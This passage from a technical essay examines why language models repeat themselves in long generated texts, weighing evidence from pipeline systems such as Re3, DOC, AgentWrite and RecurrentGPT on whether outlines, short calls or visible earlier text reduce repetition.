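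A program can also check each segment and request another version if it finds a problem. Re3, for example, includes a filter against repetition. Such filters work better on small pieces. With the same risk of a loop as before, about 10% of 1,000-word segments and 33% of 4,000-word stories contain one. Suppose a perfect filter allows one new attempt whenever it finds a loop. If the model writes the story in one call, a loop remains in 0.33², or about 11%, of stories. If it writes four segments and each can be retried once, a loop remains in 1 − (1 − 0.096²)⁴, or about 4%. The pipeline produces fewer stories with loops in this example, even though the model is just as likely to start one. A filter that examines each segment separately would still miss a paragraph that two segments share.

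### AgentWrite with and without the earlier text

AgentWrite makes several of these changes but keeps all earlier text visible to the model. GPT-4o first divides the request into paragraphs, each with a main point and a target of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes each paragraph in a separate call. Every prompt contains the original request, the whole outline, all the text so far and the outline entry for the next paragraph. The prompt ends with an instruction to write only that paragraph and not to repeat the existing text. AgentWrite therefore uses short calls without a context reset, so hiding earlier text cannot explain any improvement over a single call.

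Bai and colleagues also tested a parallel version, in which GPT-4o writes all the paragraphs at once and so can't see the others. They used 120 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, each with a stated length. GPT-4o then scored the texts for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. The table gives the average of the six scores, out of 100:

| Method | All requests | 2,000 to 4,000 words | 4,000 to 20,000 words |
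|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 91.8 | 93.0 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite, in sequence | 91.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, in parallel | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 |

The overall scores understate the differences because the researchers used the pipeline only for the 58 requests of 2,000 words or more and kept the single-call texts for the other 62.

Comparing sequential with parallel writing nearly isolates the effect of letting the model see the earlier text. Both versions used an outline and short calls, and they met the requested lengths about equally well. Without the earlier text, quality fell by 4.6 points on the medium requests and 6.6 points on the longest. Bai and colleagues highlight a 6% drop in coherence, although the two coherence scores they list, 93.3 and 88.5, are 4.8 points apart. They conclude that the model needs the earlier text.

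Hiding the earlier paragraphs lowered all six scores for these texts. Whether it made them more repetitive is less certain, because none of the scores measured repetition and a text can lose coherence without repeating itself, for instance if Marta's boat has a different name in every paragraph. The longest category also contained only 27 requests, and GPT-4o was judging its own writing.

The single-call scores are harder to use because GPT-4o fell far short of the longest requests, writing an average of 1,549 words in one call when asked for an average of 8,000. AgentWrite came much closer to the requested lengths. Across all requests, it scored five points higher than the single call for breadth and depth but lower for coherence and clarity.

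Bai and colleagues noticed restated paragraphs and frequent summaries in the output of sequential AgentWrite, where the model had all the earlier text and an explicit instruction not to repeat it. Missing history therefore can't explain either one. Overlapping outline items could, and so could self-reinforcement, because the model could copy the earlier wording. The summaries could also appear because the model treats each paragraph as a complete reply. The researchers made these observations while examining the outputs and give no counts, so there is little basis for choosing between these explanations.

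### Restated headings inside one long call

Pipelines usually restate the structure of a text by starting a new call. He et al. restated the structure within a single call, so their study is a useful test of whether the new call is necessary.

Researchers asked models from 2024 and 2025 for stories, diaries, code and other texts of 5 to 500 sections, and ran each request five times. The models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections and never completed a longer one. Many stopped early or skipped to the last section. Others fell into loops. In one novel about a seaside town, chapters 2 to 18 were normal, the grammar broke down in chapters 19 and 20, and chapter 21 turned into an endless list of phrases such as "greatly esteemed".

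Training a model to write at length did not prevent repetition. LongWriter-8B, which Bai and colleagues trained on AgentWrite's outputs, wrote an average of 6,320 words when asked for a story with 100 sections. A study by He and colleagues found that some of the model's extra length was meaningless repetition.

To look for a cause, He and colleagues measured the model's attention to the words in the prompt that stated the requirements. For each new token, they averaged the attention weights on those words across all heads and layers. The average normally jumped at the start of each section. In one diary by Qwen2.5-3B, the jumps stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. They describe this evidence as correlational. Fading attention to the prompt might cause the repetition or result from it, since a model can copy its last sentence with little attention to the prompt.

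The remedy, GLoBo, changes the scores from which the model calculates each token's probability. It counts the current section's length. When the section reaches its target, GLoBo waits for a full stop or a line break and then adds a large number, β, to the score of the next heading. This multiplies a token's odds by e^β, so β = 10 would raise a probability of 1% to 99.6%. If no full stop or line break appears within about 100 more tokens, GLoBo boosts the heading anyway. It also blocks the end token before the last section and bans conversational phrases such as "I hope these".

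GLoBo reduced the share of three-word runs that were repeats from 69.3% to 3.9%, and the share of four-word runs from 68.7% to 2.7%. The rates without GLoBo had a standard deviation of about 36 points, so some texts were probably almost entirely repetition while others had much less. On a task with 100 sections, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 10 sections by itself and 88 with GLoBo, and its average output rose from 445 words to 15,651.

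The model kept the earlier text in its context throughout and never started a new call, so avoiding collapse did not require a context reset or shorter calls. It did not require much of a plan either. In the diary task, a heading gives the number of the day, which signals a new entry but does not specify what happens in it.

A heading might end a loop because the model tends to copy patterns from its context. Inside a loop, earlier occurrences of the most recent words are followed by more of the same words. After a heading such as "Day 20", the closest examples are the earlier headings, each of which introduced a new entry, so copying that pattern takes the model out of the loop. If this is right, pipelines get some of their benefit from restating the structure at regular intervals, and researchers who compare a pipeline with a single call would wrongly credit that benefit to the outline's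 content or to the shorter calls.

The headings may not explain all of the reduction in repetition, because GLoBo also bans the end token and conversational phrases. Those bans seem less likely to reduce repetition, since forbidding the end token keeps a failing text going and gives a loop more room. An ordinary repetition penalty improved the structure of the text much less, and the same model reached only about 22 of the 100 sections. Raising the temperature evidently does not reliably prevent loops in long texts. It made catastrophic loops more frequent, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared at high temperatures in reasoning models.

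If a diary's narrator, Jeff, had the same argument with his manager on day 12 and day 30 in different words, the repetition counts would also miss it. An outline with a different event for each day would steer the model away from this kind of repetition, but a numbered heading would not.

### Summaries, retrieved passages and isolated chapters

Among pipelines that do cut the earlier text, the main difference is what they put in its place. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RecurrentGPT*, replaced it with a memory written in ordinary language. Their system, built on ChatGPT, writes a novel in steps of 200 to 400 words. Each prompt contains:

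- the last paragraph
- a summary of recent events, 10 to 20 sentences long
- a few older passages, which the system finds by searching for text similar to the current plan
- a plan of three to five sentences for the next paragraph

At each step, the model writes a paragraph, updates a summary and proposes three plans for the next step. Given another prompt, the model then chooses and revises one of the plans in place of a human user. The system therefore plans one step ahead and has no outline of the whole novel.

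A summary can reduce repetition because it records that Marta has found the entry without preserving the sentences in which she found it, so the model has less wording to copy. However, the same summary sentences can remain in the prompt for many calls, and the model may reuse them in several paragraphs. The search for older passages can also bring back the original wording. If the plan has Marta go back to the logbook, the search will probably retrieve the scene in which she first opened it. That scene helps the model keep the facts straight, but it also contains the wording that would be easiest to reuse.

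Zhou and colleagues had readers compare their system with a version of ChatGPT that simply kept continuing the story while older text dropped out of its context. For science fiction novels of about 6,000 words, readers judged the system's novels more coherent in 86.5% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 14.3%. This difference reflects the plan, the summary and the search together. The researchers then removed parts of the memory separately while keeping the plans:

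| Part removed (science fiction) | Full system more coherent | Reduced system more coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of recent events | 65.1% | 31.0% |
| Search for older passages | 71.3% | 27.8% |

In these results, as in parallel AgentWrite, the model wrote less coherent text when it had less information about the earlier parts. A few of the percentage pairs in the study add up to more than 100%, so the exact figures need some care. Readers judged only interest and coherence. Zhou and colleagues say that ordinary ChatGPT became repetitive or less coherent after a few hundred tokens, but they did not measure repetition in either system.

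*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, takes the opposite approach for research reports. Its system first searches the web and builds an outline in which each chapter cites its evidence. It then clears the context and writes all the chapters in parallel, which is meant to save time and keep irrelevant material out of the prompt. Each call receives the user's request, the outline of its own chapter and the evidence cited there. Afterwards, the model receives all the drafts, connects them and evens out the style.

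This design has no memory during the writing, so it must prevent duplication through the outline or remove it in the final edit. The outline can keep two chapters from having the same subject, but each writer still has to decide how much background to give. Three chapters on battery recycling might all begin by explaining why batteries are hard to recycle. *SearchArt* reports a score of 52.55 on a benchmark for research reports, compared with 44.70 for the team's starting model. The team also trained the model further, so the improvement is not evidence for or against isolated chapters.

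Other recent systems give each call some information about the rest of the report. *TVIR* (2026) describes a system that writes sections in order and gives each call the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the earlier sections, partly to reduce redundancy. The system in *CogGen* (2026) writes sections in parallel but gives every call the outline of the whole report, and a reviewing model then examines the complete draft. The model can see from the outline that another section will cover a topic, but not which facts or examples that section has used.

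The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents research and write their sections from a shared specification, without depending on sections that already exist. A program then joins the sections and keeps their text "even when content overlaps". Later, an editing stage makes decisions about the report as a whole and issues directions for revising the sections. This design treats duplication as a normal result of writing sections independently, but it doesn't show how common duplication is.

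*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) finds that research systems often repeat content across sections with slight changes in wording, and attributes this to relying too heavily on a few sources, so isolation between calls may not be the main cause. The researchers detect the repetition by dividing each report into paragraphs and having a model check them for overlapping content. If they are right about the cause, showing the model its earlier sections may not help much, because a model with only three useful sources has little new material for the next section.

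Where the duplication occurs could help to show whether thin evidence or isolated writing caused it. Thin evidence should produce overlap mainly between sections that cite the same sources. Isolated writing should also produce overlap between sections with different sources, especially in introductions, definitions and conclusions, because what these need to include depends on what the reader has already been told.

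## Experiments that keep the short calls and remove the outline

Removing the outline while keeping the short calls should make a pipeline's text more repetitive if the outline is what reduces repetition, and should change little if the short calls are responsible. Researchers have run several experiments of roughly this kind, mostly to show that a plan improves the plot.

The most useful experiment is the 2022 study of Re3, because Yang and colleagues asked readers about repetition and reported the answers for each version separately. But the study is old and used GPT-3, whose stories often became incoherent within a few hundred words. Current models may need an outline less or follow it better.

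### Re3 and its rolling window

Re3 starts from a premise a few sentences long. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 adds a setting, up to three characters and an outline of three points. A version without instruction tuning then writes four passages of 256 tokens for each point, which makes a story of twelve passages and 2,000 to 2,500 words. For each passage, the model typically writes ten candidates, and the Rewrite module picks the one that best fits the preceding passage and the current outline point. An Edit module then corrects contradictory facts about the characters.

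Yang and colleagues compared Re3 with ROLLING, a rolling-window system that has no outline and writes in short calls, each given only the premise and the most recent stretch of text. ROLLING uses the same plain GPT-3 as Re3, also writes 256 tokens per call and ends the story in the same way. Both systems limit the prompt and the new passage to a combined 1,024 tokens. A variant, ROLLING-FT, differs only in using GPT-3 fine-tuned on several hundred passages from long stories.

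Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read pairs of stories, each pair written from one of 100 premises. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the story with the more coherent plot and the one closer to the premise. They could also choose both or neither. For each story, they marked any of five listed writing problems that applied, including "Highly repetitive".

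| Comparison | Version | Coherent | Relevant to the premise | Highly repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 and ROLLING | Re3 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 30% |
| | ROLLING | 45.7% | 44.0% | 29% |
| Re3 and ROLLING-FT | Re3 | 60.0% | 65.3% | 30% |
| | ROLLING-FT | 48.7% | 49.3% | 31% |

Re3 produced clearly better plots, but readers called its stories repetitive about as often as those from the rolling windows.

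Re3 and ROLLING differed in more than the outline, and two of the other differences should have made Re3 less repetitive. Re3 rejects a passage if it repeats a run of five or more words, either within itself or from the prompt, or if two of its sentences are nearly identical. ROLLING has no such filter. Re3's prompt also contains less of the story's earlier wording. It includes only the last passage in full, while ROLLING's includes up to 768 tokens of the story. If self-reinforcement was causing much of the repetition, this difference alone should have reduced it in Re3.

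The filter compares each new passage only with itself and the prompt, so it can miss a sentence repeated from six passages earlier. Re3 could therefore have had fewer loops within passages but still repeated itself across them, and a single tick for the whole story would not show which kind of repetition occurred.

Truncation, rather than the outline, may explain part of the gap in relevance between Re3 and ROLLING. ROLLING cuts its prompt from the left, where the premise sits, when the prompt exceeds 768 tokens. If the cut applies to the premise too, the prompt no longer contains it by the fourth passage, whereas Re3 keeps including its plan in the prompt.

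### Removing the plan from Re3

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of Re3 one at a time, a kind of experiment known as an ablation. In each row of the table, the first figure is for the full system and the second for the version without that part:

| Part removed | Coherent | Relevant to the premise | Highly repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 63.3% → 46.7% | 63.7% → 50.7% | 25% → 21% |
| Rewrite | 56.0% → 42.3% | 63.3% → 42.7% | 17% → 14% |
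| Edit | 57.3% → 60.3% | 59.3% → 59.3% | 25% → 25% |

The version without the Plan module generates text exactly as ROLLING does but keeps the Rewrite and Edit modules, so it comes closer to isolating the plan's effect than ROLLING did. If planning explains the reduced repetition, removing the plan should make more stories repetitive. Instead, slightly fewer stories were repetitive, while coherence fell by almost 17 points and relevance by 13. The plan improved the plot but had no measurable effect on repetition.

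Even this ablation removes more than the outline. It also removes the setting, the character descriptions, and the structured prompt with its summary of recent events, and gives the model a longer stretch of the story's own text instead. Reranking changes too, because the Rewrite module normally scores each candidate against the current outline point and this version has none. If the summary or the reranking affects repetition, this ablation can't separate that effect from the plan's.

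### How much the readers' answers can show

Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in repetition but gave no interval for it. The rough calculation that follows is not theirs. They do not state how many judgments each ablation rests on, but the percentages fit 300 per version, as in the main experiment. (One of them is 50.3%, which is 151 out of 300 and can't come from 100 or 150 judgments.) The standard error of the four-point difference is then

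√(0.25 × 0.75/300 + 0.21 × 0.79/300) ≈ 0.034

and the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about −0.03 to 0.11. The plan could have reduced the share of repetitive stories by three points or increased it by eleven.

This calculation treats the 300 judgments as independent, although three workers judged each story. If the three had always agreed, there would be only 100 independent judgments, and the interval would widen to about −0.08 to 0.16.

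The judges hardly agreed with one another. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For the total number of writing problems, kappa was 0.04 in the comparison with ROLLING and −0.04 in the ablation of the plan. Yang and colleagues give no kappa for repetition alone. The instructions help explain the disagreement, since workers were told to "quickly read or skim" two stories of 2,000 words or more in a task meant to take about five minutes. At that speed, a reader could easily miss that a scene near the end restates one from the beginning.

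Careless answers make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a worker correctly notices whether a story is repetitive with probability a, and otherwise ticks the box at random at the same overall rate. Kappa is then a², and the measured difference is a times the true difference. A kappa of 0.04 gives a = 0.2, so the measured difference would be only a fifth of the true one. Re3's repetition rate was one point higher than ROLLING's, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 8. Dividing by 0.2 gives a range from 31 points less repetition with Re3 to 41 points more. About 30% of the stories were repetitive, so even the reduction from eliminating repetition completely would fall just inside this range.

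However, the answers still contained some signal. Workers also agreed poorly about coherence, with a kappa of 0.08 in the ablation of the plan, but the plan's effect on coherence was large enough to detect. An effect of that size on repetition would probably have been detected too. The comparison is imperfect because workers judged coherence by comparing the stories directly but judged repetition one story at a time.

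Different groups of workers also seem to have used different standards for "highly repetitive". Each comparison had its own workers, and the share of Re3's stories they labeled this way ranged from 17% to 30%, although the system was the same every time. That spread is larger than any difference between Re3 and a reduced version. It doesn't bias the comparisons, since the same workers judged both stories in a pair.

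The ablation of the Rewrite module is a check on whether readers' answers are a reliable measure of repetition. The module contains the repetition filter, so removing it should make stories more repetitive, but readers ticked the box for repetition slightly less often. Yang and colleagues describe this version as lacking the module's reranking, so they may have left the filter in place. If they removed the filter too, the readers' answers did not reflect the loss of a component built to prevent repetition, and could just as easily have failed to reflect an effect of the outline.

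The Re3 study is therefore weak evidence against the planning explanation. Planning is unlikely to have a very large effect on the repetition readers notice, but the study could have missed a moderate one. The study can't show whether short calls help, because no version wrote the story in one call. Counting repeated n-grams would answer part of the question without any readers. Yang and colleagues released their stories, which divide into segments of 256 tokens, so anyone could calculate the within-segment and cross-segment parts of rep-n for each version.

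### Loops in spite of short calls

In a footnote, Yang and colleagues mention a rolling window that they abandoned. It used the instruction-tuned GPT-3 instead of the plain one, and its stories often turned into highly repetitive text or gibberish. They judged it too poor for a formal comparison, so there are no figures. The short calls and limited view of the earlier text that it shared with ROLLING did not prevent loops.

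This may happen for the same reason that the speech models kept repeating themselves while discarding old speech. A rolling window of 768 tokens holds the last three passages, so once a loop has filled three passages, the window contains only repeated text for the model to continue.

*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a successor to Re3 by the same four researchers, uses even shorter calls. The model writes only 64 tokens at a time, from a much more detailed outline. In one experiment, 20 people wrote premises, edited the outlines and commented on the results. One complained that DOC sometimes got stuck in a "loop" of dialogue about who was faster. Another noticed several paragraphs that began in exactly the same way, without saying which system wrote them. These are single remarks, but they show that loops can occur even with a detailed outline and very short calls.

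The contrast between the two rolling windows also suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the outline. With plain GPT-3, adding an outline changed the share of repetitive stories by one percentage point, but with instruction-tuned GPT-3, the rolling window failed so often that the researchers abandoned it. *DOC* suggests that instruction-tuned models can write worse story passages because they are trained to handle ordinary requests rather than to continue a long prompt.

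The little evidence available suggests that an outline would not have helped the instruction-tuned model. When Yang and colleagues tried an earlier version of the model as the writer inside Re3, it frequently repeated sections of the prompt, and the plan in that prompt gave it more text to copy.

### How an outline can fail or backfire

An outline can give each segment different content only if the model follows it, and the models in these systems often did not. *DOC* had a person check whether each event at the lowest level of the outline happened in the matching passage or the ones next to it. Only 37.8% of the events did when the part of DOC that steers the wording towards the outline was switched off, even though the system still chose each passage from eight candidates, partly by how well they matched the outline. Re3's stories also left out parts of their three-point outlines. A small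 effect on repetition could therefore mean that planning does little, or that these models followed too little of the plan for it to matter.

An outline can also cause repetition if it is too coarse. Re3 writes four passages for each outline point, with that point in the prompt each time. If the first passage already covers the event in the outline point, the model is still prompted to write that event for the next three.

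This seems to have happened in the story that Re3 wrote for the first premise in its evaluation. In the first outline point, Diane discovers that her husband, Mark, is cheating on her. Mark admits to an affair with Karen Johnson in the opening lines of the story. A few paragraphs later he reveals that Karen Johnson is his lover, and Diane is shocked, as if she had not heard it before. Then he tells her again how long the affair has been going on. He apologises at least three times. The wording changes each time, so the filter for five-word runs would catch little. One story can't show that the outline was the cause, since a model without an outline may also write the same confession twice.

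Yang and colleagues varied the number of passages per outline point while keeping the outlines the same. Readers compared the usual four passages with two, and separately with six, on 50 stories. In the first comparison, stories averaged 1.29 writing problems with two passages and 1.45 with four. In the second, they averaged 1.77 with six and 1.68 with four. Most differences were not significant. The researchers did not report repetition separately, but they noticed that the model could become repetitive over longer stretches. Spreading an outline point over more passages could explain this, but so could the greater length of the story, because the two changed together.

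Re3's outlines are coarse, so DOC makes them much more detailed. It expands each main point into smaller events, usually two or three at a time, down to a third level, and filters out any event too similar to another in the outline. For each of the smallest events, the model writes until scores from two other models indicate that the passage covers the event, or until the passage reaches 512 tokens. This means the model no longer has to write 1,000 tokens for an event that needs only 100.

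To make the model follow such a detailed outline, DOC has a controller. This is a small model that estimates how well the passage so far matches the current event. Its estimate changes the score of each possible next token:

new score = writing model's score + strength × controller's score

Suppose Marta is meant to hear a boat, and the controller rates a passage as twice as likely to match that event if it continues with "boat" rather than "kettle". At a strength of 3, the controller multiplies the odds of "boat" over "kettle" by 2³, or 8, and at a strength of 9, by 2⁹, or 512. DOC starts the strength at 0 for each event and raises it by 3 with every new passage until the event is covered, up to a limit of 10.

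The controller raised the share of planned low-level events that occurred in the text from 37.8% to 58.5%. But Yang and colleagues observed, though did not measure, that increasing its strength further made the text narrower and more repetitive. The formula makes this plausible, because a strong controller keeps rewarding words that match the event even after the model has described it. Following the plan more closely can therefore make the text repeat the plan's content more often.

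The story can also get ahead of the outline. Marta is supposed to hear the boat in the second segment and row to the village in the third. If the model already has her row to the village in the second segment, the third outline item prompts it to write the same trip again. When the researchers tried showing Re3 the upcoming plot points, it tended to write later events too early, which is the first half of this problem.

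Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, argue that fixed outlines lead to repeated and contradictory content for this kind of reason. Their system, DOME, starts with a rough five-part outline. It expands each part into three detailed items only when the story reaches that part, after looking up what the model has already written. The lookup uses simple facts stored as subject, action, object and chapter, such as "Marta, finds, entry, 1". A planner given this fact should be less likely to plan the discovery twice.

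Wang and colleagues credit the dynamic outline with a 6.87% improvement in Ent-2. Ent-2 usually means the entropy of a text's two-word runs, which is higher when the runs are more varied. It equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is run i's share of all two-word runs. The sentence about the locked door in the first section has eight two-word runs. Two distinct runs occur twice and four occur once, so the entropy is 2.5 bits. It would be 3 bits if all eight were different.

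The improvement fits the idea that an outline works better when the planner can adjust it to the story. Its implications for planning in general are less clear. Entropy tends to rise with the length of a text, so the comparison is informative only if the stories are of similar length. The dynamic outline also depends on information about the earlier story, and a model given that information without an outline might repeat itself less too.

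### What other ablations really remove

Researchers often label a version of their system "no outline" or "without plan" when it still has one. For example, Yang and colleagues' DOC-NOOUTLINE removes the detailed levels of DOC's outline but keeps the top level. It also writes a fixed amount of text for each outline point and keeps the controller at a fixed strength. Comparing it with DOC therefore tests the combined effect of a less detailed outline and these two other changes.

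Readers judged passages from ten stories. They found 73.5% of the full system's passages coherent and 61.8% of the reduced system's, a difference that was not significant. The difference in relevance to the outline was larger, with 64.7% of the full system's passages judged relevant and 41.2% of the reduced system's.

DOC's rolling baseline also has an outline. Its prompt contains the premise, the current top-level outline point and as much of the recent story as fits. Readers found 80.8% of DOC's passages coherent, compared with 38.0% of the baseline's. Having an outline can't explain this gap, since both systems had one.

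Yang and colleagues do not report repetition separately for DOC. Their appendix counts five kinds of writing problems, including repetition, and gives an average of 1.00 problems per story for DOC and 1.17 for Re3, based on 20 stories. They left these counts out of their main results because they saw the problems as unrelated to what DOC was meant to improve. They did not expect DOC's unusually detailed outline to reduce repetition much.

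A repetition penalty applied during decoding would also have hidden some of the effect. DOC used OPT-175B, an openly available model about the size of GPT-3. The researchers found it often repetitive, so they made recently used tokens less probable, both in DOC and in the comparison systems. The penalty shrinks by 2% with each new token, so it halves after about 34 tokens and has almost disappeared after 256. It therefore reduces loops within a passage, with or without an outline, but has almost no effect on a phrase that returns several passages later.

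*RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes encyclopedia articles from web sources. The system makes an outline, gathers information and then decides which sections depend on which others. For example, a section on how a program works might need to come before one on its limitations. The researchers use "writing plan" to mean these dependencies, not the outline, and the model writes the sections in an order that follows them.

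Their "without plan" version keeps the outline but drops the dependencies between sections and writes all the sections in parallel. Much as in the parallel version of AgentWrite, the model can't see related sections while it writes, so the ablation tests the effect of visible history. Even the full system shows the model only part of the article. With GPT-4o, the plans averaged 8.4 sections and 11.9 links between them, so a typical section could draw on only one or two others.

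Gu and colleagues report that writing the sections in isolation produced redundant content, because each one tried to cover several aspects of the topic. They give no count of the redundancy. Their other scores, for articles on 100 topics, mostly fell:

| Measure (GPT-4o) | With the writing plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation, out of 5 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Relevance, out of 5 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
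| Factual claims per article | 448 | 365 |
| Share of claims that were accurate | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Information diversity | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The identical diversity scores probably measure the variety of the search results rather than of the articles, so they would not contradict the report of redundancy. Gu and colleagues describe the score in one place as the variety of information in the articles and in another as the variety of information that the search found. The search comes before the writing plan, so removing the plan would not change the search results, which would explain why the score is the same to three decimal places. The number of claims fell by 19%, perhaps because repeated material displaced new facts. The articles may also have been shorter, since the researchers credit the plan with making longer articles possible.

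If the redundancy is real, it counts against a simple version of the planning explanation, because the outline gave every section its own heading and topic, yet the sections still overlapped when each was written without access to the others. The redundancy would also support the expectation that hiding earlier text can increase restated content.

### A planner against writing in one step

*EIPE-text* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns to plan from existing stories and talks. The system extracts a plan from each text, checks whether a model can answer questions about the text from the plan alone, and corrects the plan until it can. A model then uses the finished plans as examples when planning new text.

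The researchers compared versions with a planner to versions that wrote the whole text in one step. Without examples, the planned texts won 76.7% of comparisons and the unplanned ones won 20.9%. With five examples, the planned texts won 88.2% or 70.6%, depending on how the researchers chose the examples.

These differences are large, but almost everything about the writing process changed at once. The versions with a planner also wrote in short steps, using a modified form of RecurrentGPT with its summaries and its search for older passages, while the versions without a planner had none of these. In the table of invented scores from the first section, this compares opposite corners, so it can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the short calls.

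Another comparison in the same study comes much closer. You and colleagues also tested their system against RecurrentGPT itself, which plans only one step ahead. Both wrote novels of about 4,500 words in short steps with a similar memory. The main difference was that You and colleagues inserted a plan for the whole novel into that memory. Three people judged each pair of novels, for 120 prompts:

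| Judged by people | With a plan for the whole novel | RecurrentGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 64.2% | 59.2% |
| Relevant | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Interesting | 56.7% | 60.0% |

The pattern resembles that in Re3, with a clear gain in relevance and a smaller one in coherence. The five-point gain in coherence is far below the margins in the comparison with one-step writing, though the two sets of figures come from different kinds of judgment. Nobody judged repetition. The slightly lower score for interest could reflect more repetition, or only a more predictable plot.

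You and colleagues also compared plans of different quality. GPT-4 planned short lectures in the style of TED talks, either with no examples or with 20 of the extracted plans. The rest of the writing process was the same. With GPT-4 as the judge, talks planned with examples won 75.2% of comparisons and those planned without examples won 22.5%. This shows that the content of a plan can matter when the number and length of the calls stay the same. The criteria were coherence, interest, relevance and inspiration, so a talk could have won without being less repetitive.

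The table brings together what each comparison changed and what happened to repetition:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What the researchers removed or changed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 and ROLLING | Model, call length, window, approximate story length | Plan, summaries, reranking, repetition filter, editing | Readers marked 30% of Re3's stories and 29% of ROLLING's |
| Re3 and ROLLING-FT | Call length, window, approximate story length | The same parts, and the model had extra training on stories | 30% with Re3, 31% with ROLLING-FT |
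| Re3 with and without the Plan module | Model, call length, reranking, editing | Outline, setting, characters, structured prompt | 25% with the plan, 21% without |
| Rolling window with instruction-tuned GPT-3 | Short calls, no outline | Model | Often severe, but no count |
| DOC with and without the detailed outline | Model, short calls, top-level outline | Lower outline levels, flexible passage lengths, changing control strength | No separate measurement |
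| DOC with stronger control | Outline | How strongly the controller enforces it | Higher, by the researchers' own reading |
| RAPID with and without the writing plan | Model, outline, writing by section | Order of writing, sight of related sections | More redundancy without the plan, but no count |
| EIPE-text and one-step writing | Topic | Plan, short steps, summaries, search | No measurement |
| EIPE-text and RecurrentGPT | Short steps, similar memory | Plan for the whole novel | No measurement |

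## What an outline adds when call length stays the same

An outline can assign each segment a different subject. Without one, two calls may cover the same subject if neither has the other's output in its context, and the finished text then repeats it. This can happen at any call length, so preventing it is the clearest way planning itself could reduce repetition.

### Ten calls and twenty topics

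Suppose a program asks a model for ten segments of an article about lighthouses, and each call sees only the title of the article. There are 20 topics that a segment could cover, such as lamps, shipwrecks and keepers' families, and each call picks one at random. If topic i has probability pᵢ, the chance that none of n calls picks it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct topics is therefore

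Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If all 20 topics are equally likely, ten calls cover 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8.0 topics on average. Liu and colleagues use the same formula to count distinct words. About two of the ten segments therefore repeat a topic that another segment has covered. All ten calls pick different topics only 6.5% of the time.

A model with a favourite topic does worse. If shipwrecks have probability one half and the other 19 topics share the rest, each of those has probability 1/38, and the expected number is

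(1 − 0.5¹⁰) + 19 × [1 − (37/38)¹⁰] ≈ 5.4

On average, five of the ten segments are about shipwrecks. If the model follows an outline with ten distinct items, the text covers ten topics. That is about 2.0 more than without an outline when all topics are equally likely, and about 4.6 more when shipwrecks are the most likely topic. Outlines should therefore help most where a model's choices are most predictable.

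The outline's items are distinct because the model writes the whole list in one call and can see the first five items when it chooses the sixth. Ten isolated calls that each wrote one outline item would duplicate topics as often as ten isolated segments do. An outline works partly because it shortens the history the model sees, and ten lines are easier to check for duplicates than 10,000 words.

A model that is given its earlier text can avoid repeating topics without an outline. Suppose each call avoids the topics already covered with probability a and otherwise picks at random from the 20 equally likely topics. Once the text covers d different topics, the next call adds a new one with probability 1 − (1 − a) × d/20. With a = 0.8, ten calls cover about 9.6 topics, so an outline adds less than half a topic. Outlines should therefore matter more in a system that writes chapters in parallel,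 like the one in *SearchArt*, than in AgentWrite, which gives the model everything written so far.

An outline reduces repetition between segments. Assigning lamps to one segment and shipwrecks to the next does not make a loop within the lamps segment less likely, and both segments can still end with the same sentence about the lighthouse keeper's solitude. Rep-n may miss much of the improvement, as it can whenever content is restated in different words.

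### Plans for a text written in one call

Researchers can rule out call length as an explanation by having the model write the whole text in one call, with and without a plan. Yao et al. (2019), in *Plan-and-Write*, ran an early experiment close to this with five-sentence stories. Their system turns a title into a storyline and then into a story, either planning the entire storyline first (static planning) or alternating between planning and writing (dynamic planning). In both human and automatic evaluations, stories with an explicit storyline were more diverse, coherent and on topic than stories without a full plan. The automatic evaluation included measures of repetition, so this is direct evidence for the planning explanation. But five sentences leave little room for the kind of repetition that occurs in a 4,000-word story.

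*MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020) compares static and dynamic planning again, with a model of 124 million parameters. The model predicts keywords for the story, retrieves related sentences from an outside source of knowledge, and writes from them. In the static version, it predicts all the keywords and knowledge sentences from the story's first sentence. The table gives the repetition scores, where lower is better:

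| | Plan made step by step | Whole plan made first |
|---|---|---|
| With retrieved knowledge | 20.04 | 23.87 |
| Without retrieved knowledge | 23.59 | 23.98 |

Step-by-step planning lowered the score by 3.8 points when the model had retrieved knowledge and by only 0.4 points when it didn't. *MEGATRON-CNTRL* attributes this to knowledge retrieved for each new sentence guiding that sentence more directly than knowledge retrieved at the start. Here, repetition fell because each sentence had specific new material, not because the model planned further ahead. Yao et al., using an older type of network, had found static planning better. Call length may also have affected the comparison in *MEGATRON-CNTRL*, because the static version wrote the entire story from its plan while the step-by-step version repeatedly stopped to plan.

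*Plan Before You Write* (Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov, 2025) tested a much larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The long plan takes twelve steps, in which the model works out what the protagonist wants, invents a plot twist and a climax, and revises some of its earlier ideas. In one step, it looks for redundant details that don't advance the plot. It then writes the story in a thirteenth step. Planning takes many calls, but the model writes the story in a single call with or without a plan.

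An automatic rater scored stories for 50 prompts by answering yes/no questions about their narrative structure:

| Version of Gemini 1.5 Pro | Score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 21.6% |
| Short plan, covering three aspects of the story | 38.2% |
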